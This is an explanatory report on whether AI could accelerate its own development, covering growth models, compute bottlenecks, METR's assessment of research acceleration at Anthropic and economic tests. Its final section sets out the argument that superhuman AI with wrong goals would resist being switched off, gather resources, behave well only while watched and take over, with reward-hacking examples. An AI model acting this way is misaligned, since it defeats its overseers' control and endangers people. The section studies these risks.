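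I trust this estimate less than its distance from 1 might suggest. The 60 percent depends on how common very long tasks are, and only 15 of the tasks METR paid skilled professionals to complete took more than four hours. METR also chose the tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match those of real research projects. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

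To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs. In 95 percent of them, efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52 and capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. Both were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, which therefore ended in an explosion. In 37 percent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 percent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 percent neither did.

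The 49 percent depends on which published estimates went into the ranges and how much weight each received, and Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and it counts superhuman research judgment only as an efficiency gain. The more durable finding is that efficiency is likely to be the limiting factor, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. A policymaker who wanted to prevent an explosion could therefore achieve more by slowing gains in efficiency than gains in capability. At the central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough.

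### The most useful measurement

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

Prices give only a rough idea of this rate. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. But part of the fall comes from better hardware and companies' pricing decisions. Companies can also spend more compute on training a model so that it costs less to run, which they couldn't keep doing if compute stopped growing. After adjusting for hardware, researchers found a gain of about threefold a year, but their data covered only a small set of open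 models from April 2024 to November 2025.

An AI company could estimate r much better by giving each new model the same set of research tasks, recording how much compute the model needs to complete them, and comparing the trend with the growth of its research effort. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to help explain the trend, such as testing how much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. With those figures, outsiders could estimate r for the companies where an explosion would start, instead of inferring it from academic papers and the prices of open models.

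## What could slow or stop the acceleration

An r above 1 would produce an explosion only if nothing else held research back. Chan and colleagues write that research might be held back by a shortage of compute or data, by tasks that AI can't do, or by steps, such as training runs, that take a long time however good the researchers are.

### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, and the tests can use a lot of compute. A company could run a million of these systems and have most of them waiting for compute to run their tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for training new models and for running AI researchers as separate bottlenecks. A shortage of compute for experiments or training could prevent an explosion that Tadepalli's model allows.

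Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute. They combined the two as follows:

research effort = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, γ sets their relative weight, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. In the table, K is 1 and γ is one half.

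| Research labor | Research effort if σ is 0.5 | Research effort if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5 and compute is fixed, adding researchers can never double the research effort. When σ is above 1, labor can make up for fixed compute, and an explosion only requires r to be above 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people could then set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

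They estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can replace researchers, companies should respond by buying far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that each doubling of pay relative to the price of compute leads to about six times as much compute per employee.

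But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size cost more each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, and pay made up a shrinking share of research costs, as would happen if companies couldn't replace experiments with researchers. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

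The two versions give opposite answers because only the second assumes that a useful experiment has to grow with the leading models. Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate may largely reflect the assumption. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

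One reply to the bottleneck argument is that experiments can stay small. If researchers can trust results from runs a thousandth the size of the real one, they can do a thousand experiments with the same compute. Chan and colleagues point out that people already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research could improve the method. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage of any size doesn't change whether the bottleneck stops the acceleration. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating for this to make a difference.

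Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials, which could settle more than another analysis of past spending. For example, a company could give some research teams ten times as many AI researchers, some ten times as much compute, some both and some neither. If the extra researchers helped only the teams that also had extra compute, compute would be a bottleneck. The company would then have to test the teams' discoveries in a full-sized training run, because an improvement that works only in small models would make the researchers look more useful than they were.

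### The time each generation takes

Some steps in AI development would take time even for a company with unlimited compute. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The time for one full turn of the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, depends on what is being improved. An AI system can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, while better pre-training takes months and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

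Whether capability could reach infinity at a definite date depends on how fast the generation time shrinks. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If the later generations take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no such date. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, the total time approaches two years, and capability could reach infinity at that point.

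| Generation | Years elapsed if the nth generation takes 1/n years | Years elapsed if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 20 | 3.60 | 1.999998 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | just under 2 |

If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the twentieth takes about one minute, and infinitely many generations fit into two years. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, because the third and fourth generations together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and every doubled group after that. About 270 million generations would fit into the first twenty years, but capability would still be finite at the end of them.

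Under Ord's singularity theorem, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. Greatly exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by two to the power of its current level. If the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds fit into about 101 years, and capability becomes infinite even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

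Any minimum time per round of improvement rules out a finite-time singularity, in which capability becomes infinite by a certain date. If no round can take less than a week, at most about 52 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. But growth can still be extremely fast. If each round adds the square of current capability, then capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With six-month rounds, that is a three-million-fold increase in two and a half years. The corresponding continuous equation, which has no delay, reaches infinity after six months.

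Li and colleagues found the same when they put a fixed delay into Jones's equation. If r is above 1, the number of completed doublings eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. With their r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, that number would eventually grow about 3.7-fold each year.

The theorem removes the infinity from the models, but people living through such growth would hardly notice the difference. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress each year. He finds it plausible that generation times would fall until they hit a floor, with growth accelerating and then settling into a much faster exponential before leveling off. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third would not be evidence of a coming singularity, but if the pattern lasted a year,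 capability would rise about 310-fold.

For planning, the minimum generation time matters more. People might be able to inspect and test each new system if generations took three months, but not if they took three hours. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues mention that a company might get around slow training runs by continuing to train one model instead of starting again, or by making training efficient enough to do in a few weeks what used to take months. Nobody knows how much either method could shorten a generation.

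Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats limits on parallel work as another brake, because some research has to happen in order. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million researchers can't finish the series any sooner than one. AI that thinks faster could shorten the gaps between experiments, but the experiments themselves would still take as long as before.

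### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend 90 of them on work that AI could do and ten on decisions that only people can make. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so research could go at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's ceiling for the same 90 percent was about 370 times, because in that model, extra work on one task can partly replace work on another, which isn't possible in this project.

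Economists call tasks that hold back overall output weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Better machines for the same tasks achieve little because the remaining human work soon limits output. The estimate depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks had been automated and when.

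In their simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until about 2060. In both cases, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, so growth keeps accelerating for decades. Growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

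These simulations cover the whole economy, including work such as construction and nursing. AI research is mostly digital, so companies could automate it well before the rest of the economy. But research has weak links too. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

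*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the main reply to Jones and Tonetti. Its model links several fields of research with the rest of the economy. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In one simulation, based on recent trends in AI, companies fully automate software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and a singularity follows within six years.

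*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by the same economists, puts the threshold for an explosion at 13 percent of tasks if every sector automated the same share. Automating a task in chip research would contribute about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have diminished less.

The six-year and 13 percent figures both depend on leaving out weak links. The calculations use a standard formula, Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one task can always make up for less of another, so output has no ceiling. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks, a thousand times as much AI labor makes total output 2.5 times as large, and a million times as much makes it six times as large. With Tadepalli's formula and main value for σ, however, AI that did 13 percent of the tasks could never raise output by more than about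 43 percent.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their six-year simulation leaves out weak links, which they consider important. In a separate result, they find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset the slowdown from weak links. Tadepalli reached much the same conclusion about research inside an AI company. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an explosion could take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough. The simulation is therefore best read as a measure of how powerful the loops would be without weak links, and it gives little guidance about dates.

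Chan and colleagues cite the model as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement adds little evidence. No one has data showing which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest, so theory can't settle whether these weak links would outweigh fast automation of other tasks.

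### Chips, electricity and data

A new data center needs chips, a building, electricity and a connection to the grid. AI can't speed up construction as easily as programming, so physical supply could become a bottleneck even if research didn't. Supply limits haven't stopped growth yet. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by about 116. Electricity use would rise almost as much unless chips needed far less energy per calculation, so the pace probably can't last.

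If hardware stopped growing, better algorithms could still sustain much of the progress in AI. Since 2012, they have had about the same effect as tripling compute every year. Hardware and software together have multiplied effective compute about tenfold a year. If hardware growth stopped and software kept improving at its old pace, progress on this measure would fall to a little under half its present speed. If automation made software progress ten times as fast, total progress would be nearly five times as fast as today, even with no hardware growth.

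Dramatic change could still happen with a fixed supply of hardware if software progress doesn't need growing compute. That is doubtful, because experiments may have to keep getting larger and many past improvements in algorithms helped most in large training runs.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance at about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into a shorter time. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* compares the software feedback loop with two that involve hardware. It gives a 50 percent chance that better software could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for greater chip production. By these estimates, which are judgments rather than measurements, the hardware loops are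 more likely to sustain acceleration, but they are also slower because they depend on new equipment and factories. If a software explosion stalled, a slower one could therefore follow as AI took over more of chip design and production.

Data could run short sooner. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. The same method suits much of AI research, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster.

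Feedback is often slower and noisier in subjects such as biology than in programming and mathematics. Ord suggests that AI progress could level off in fields without reliable automatic checks, even with unlimited compute. An intelligence explosion could then stop with AI far ahead of people in programming and mathematics, while progress in medicine was still limited by the wait for laboratory results.

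## What measurements of AI progress and the economy show

An acceleration may already have begun. It could show up in how AI companies do research, in how fast their models improve, or in the growth of the wider economy. One of these could change without the others. A company could hand most of its research to AI without its models improving any faster, and models could improve much faster for years before national economic statistics changed.

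### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed usage figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the company's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labor. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing and testing a program.) Total agent time had been lower than human time until June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

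The 3.1 figure measures running time. It equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and it adds together the hours of agents that work in parallel, including those that other agents launched. An hour spent on a hopeless approach counts as much as an hour spent finding an important bug. People also still steer the agents a lot. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Each researcher ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI also had much more compute, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

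Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May its AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research results probably grew less than eightfold, because people write more code per result when code takes less effort to write. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Some of this work would never have been done without AI.

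Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate research output from the code figure. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March how much AI increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. The company suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. Such surveys warrant caution. METR had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said the report overlooked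 the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### Whether AI can choose what to try next

If agents do most of the work and people still choose the direction, progress depends heavily on those choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of the skill these choices require, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each AI model planned experiments on eight open-ended research problems. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out so that a model's programming ability wouldn't inflate its score. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts.

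The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The advantage in compute has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This apparent sharp acceleration disappears when Sherburn measures the same models by their final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both results can be right, because research often makes quick gains early on and slow ones later, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a great deal of extra compute. The compute measure is arguably more relevant for forecasting an intelligence explosion, since compute for experiments may be the bottleneck. But a change of trend that appears in only one measure is weaker evidence than one that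 appears in both.

The eight problems were also given in advance. Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answer an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60 percent of the time, and guessing would yield 50 percent. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

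Laboratory biology is harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that real laboratories had at a decision point and asked for the next step. The two best agents met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that they had failed to notice what mattered. However, the grading assumes that the laboratory's own decision was right, so an agent with a better idea would lose points.

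### How fast the models are improving

Usage and research skill are inputs to AI progress. METR (2026) points out that the pace of progress lags behind them, because nobody can observe a gain in capability until a model has it.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. According to Anthropic, the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' compute.

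Anthropic's own examples fit a fast exponential better than a growth rate that keeps rising. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and longer tasks are becoming harder to measure. METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

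The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests so that it can still measure progress when models score near the maximum on some of them. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of 2025 with 154.

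Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. These changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

AI progress sped up in 2024, but recursive self-improvement probably had little to do with it, since Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. The speedup came after people found a better way to train models. Any claim that AI is now accelerating its own development needs evidence of a later speedup.

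### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence of a later change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

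METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period began around the time Epoch's index began rising faster, so the new acceleration is in addition to the one in 2024. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
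|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

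Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data from Anthropic's released models alone could have a simpler explanation, a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the trend. When METR added unreleased models, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 and a single jump no longer fit the data. That makes a real change of pace more likely, though the data still cover only one year at one company.

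METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On that guess, AI has raised the pace by about 80 percent if the pace has doubled, but by only 24 percent if it is now 1.3 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help its competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions. METR took no payment, and its willingness to report these problems counts in its favor, but readers still have to trust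 its judgment on the attribution, which is the most important question here.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

Anthropic itself had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in a confidential version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

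The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is hard to tell whether a quantity that could be 1.3 or 3 has reached two, so a company that wants to act in time would have to act before it is sure.

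### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Models improve through better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

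Second, software research needs both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that either can partly replace the other, using the Cobb-Douglas form described earlier. Research output then rises with the square root of labor, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labor.

Third, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed keeps rising. Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

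The first step is sound if software and compute contributed about equally. The second is much less certain, because the evidence on whether labor can replace compute is poor. If it can't, no increase in labor would have tripled software progress, and METR's result would need another explanation. The staff reports add little support, because METR itself has criticized such surveys.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But even a large acceleration may not compound. For example, a tool that permanently doubled the pace of research would leave progress exponential.

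### The threshold for an acceleration that sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, calls an acceleration in AI progress self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or compute.

Suppose a company holds both fixed. Every point its models gain on Epoch's index makes the next point harder to get, because the company has used up some of the easier ideas. The company can keep up its pace only if each point also makes research productive enough to offset the added difficulty. The economists put the break-even level at about a 15 percent increase in productivity per point. Exceeding that level is the same condition as r above 1, expressed in measurable units.

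They estimate that each point has actually raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The difference compounds, so over ten points the company's research would become only 2.4 times as productive, when it would need to become about 4 times as productive. Progress would slow unless the company hired more people or bought more compute.

Anthropic's pace could double even if the figure is below the threshold, since AI can speed up a company that is also adding staff and compute. Even Cotra's tenfold speed-up may not be enough to reach it. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best models rose from 127 in February 2024 to 150 in November 2025, or about 13 points a year. If the past year brought two years' worth of progress, as METR's estimate implies, the gain was about 27 points. A tenfold speed-up over 27 points compounds at about 9 percent per point, which matches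 the economists' figure. The gain in research productivity would be smaller, because Cotra's tenfold applies only to labor.

This calculation is rough because it treats AECI and Epoch's index as if they had the same units, and because it uses an average, which can hide a rising trend. The economists think the return per point has been increasing. If most of the speed-up came in the past few months, the latest points might each have been worth more than 15 percent. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the economists, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but the estimate is close enough to the threshold that better data could change this conclusion.

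Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by just under half, and further gains on that process barely reduce it. Some parts of AI development also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip.

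Like Chan and colleagues, the economists want AI companies to publish more about how they do research. There is no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for research, though that input would grow fastest in an intelligence explosion.

### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

An acceleration inside AI companies might not reach the rest of the economy. The same economists distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could advance much faster because they are needed mostly for work that a computer can check.

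The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for accelerating growth across the wider economy in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021). He thought the outcome depended mainly on how easily information technology can replace other things. If computing gets cheaper but people still need just as much of everything else, they will spend a shrinking share of their money on computing, and the slow-growing parts of the economy will limit overall growth. If computing can replace workers and ordinary goods, its share will grow until the fast-growing part makes up nearly all of the economy.

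If a singularity were approaching, spending should shift toward the goods whose prices fall fastest, and productivity growth should rise. Capital, especially information technology, should make up a growing share of the economy's inputs, and the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income. Nordhaus found that most of these predictions failed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that he concluded a singularity was not near and would be about a century away.

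His data came from before the boom in generative AI, and some of the tests would look different now. The clearest change is in the growth of information capital. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, as noted earlier. The effect on the economy depends on how large a part of the economy that compute is. In standard growth accounting, an input adds to growth in proportion to its share of income:

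contribution to growth = share of income × growth rate of the input

A 3.3-fold annual increase in AI compute is a continuous growth rate of about 119 percent. If AI compute earned 0.1 percent of national income, it would add roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to economic growth. It would add 1.2 points at a share of 1 percent and about 12 points at a share of 10 percent, growth that no large economy has sustained. An economic singularity therefore requires AI's share of income to rise greatly while compute keeps growing at close to its present rate.

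Revenue is a rough indicator of whether spending is shifting toward AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. The price of any given level of AI performance fell steeply over the same period, so customers increased their use of AI by more than enough to offset the lower prices, as Nordhaus's test on spending requires. But any successful new product passes this test at first, because it starts with almost no share of spending.

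The rise in the growth rate is also less impressive than it looks. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. If one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold, although neither company's growth rate changes. At these rates, the total could never grow more than tenfold a year, and Anthropic would find that pace harder to maintain as it got bigger.

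The productivity test is the most important because it covers the whole economy, and it has still not been met. Rich economies still grow by a few percent a year at most. If AI were already causing an economic singularity, growth would be well above that and rising. But ordinary growth, like slow adoption, is only weak evidence about what is happening inside AI companies.

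## The case that superhuman AI would end humanity

The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone requires only that somebody builds AI far more capable than people and that this AI pursues the wrong aims. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since the AI could be developed at any speed. Nick Bostrom developed the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the institute's 2025 statement, *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments step in soon.

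The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems that can do long and difficult work will pursue goals.
2. Training doesn't reliably give them the goals their makers intended.
3. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help with most goals, so a system with the wrong goals would come into conflict with people.
4. A far more capable system would win that conflict, and nobody would survive.

### How the steps fit together

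"Goal" here describes how a system behaves, not whether it has feelings. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has a goal in the sense that it keeps steering toward a win whatever its opponent does. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects must behave similarly, because plans go wrong and the system has to find another way to get the same result. This is the best supported of the four steps, since AI companies already sell agents that work toward an objective for hours, and customers want agents that can work longer.

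The second step rests on how developers make modern AI. They write a learning procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, rather than writing in its goals directly. This can fail because the score rewards the wrong thing, or because the system learns an aim that merely coincided with high scores. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives examples of both, although he rejects the larger argument. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

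Developers can correct faults like these once they see them. But good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of safety than bad behavior is of danger, because a system might behave well only while people are watching. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that penalizing visible attempts to gain power could teach a system to gain it discreetly. MIRI compares safety tests to trying to find out whether someone would abuse power in real life by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. On this view, the first real test comes when the system is able to take over, and if it does, developers will not be able to correct the fault and try again.

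Bostrom called the idea behind the third step instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated it by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Money, computers and freedom from interference would also help with almost any task, and so would preventing anyone from changing the goal. Bostrom added that greater intelligence wouldn't correct a bad goal, since almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any aim. For example, a program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent.

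For the fourth step, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. An AI this capable might kill people to take the resources they live on or to stop them from building a rival AI. Its factories might also kill people as a side effect by making the planet too hot to live on. None of this establishes whether the AI would have the physical means to do these things.

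### What an intelligence explosion adds

People often bring a dangerous technology under control only after something has gone wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He expects serious AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. These responses take time, and faster AI progress would leave less time for them.

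METR's investigation at Anthropic, for example, took eleven weeks. In the earlier example with an r of 1.386, that is a little over half the time the first doubling of software quality takes. After six doublings, software quality would double four more times in eleven weeks, so by the time the investigators published, the company would be using AI software sixteen times as good as the software they had set out to study.

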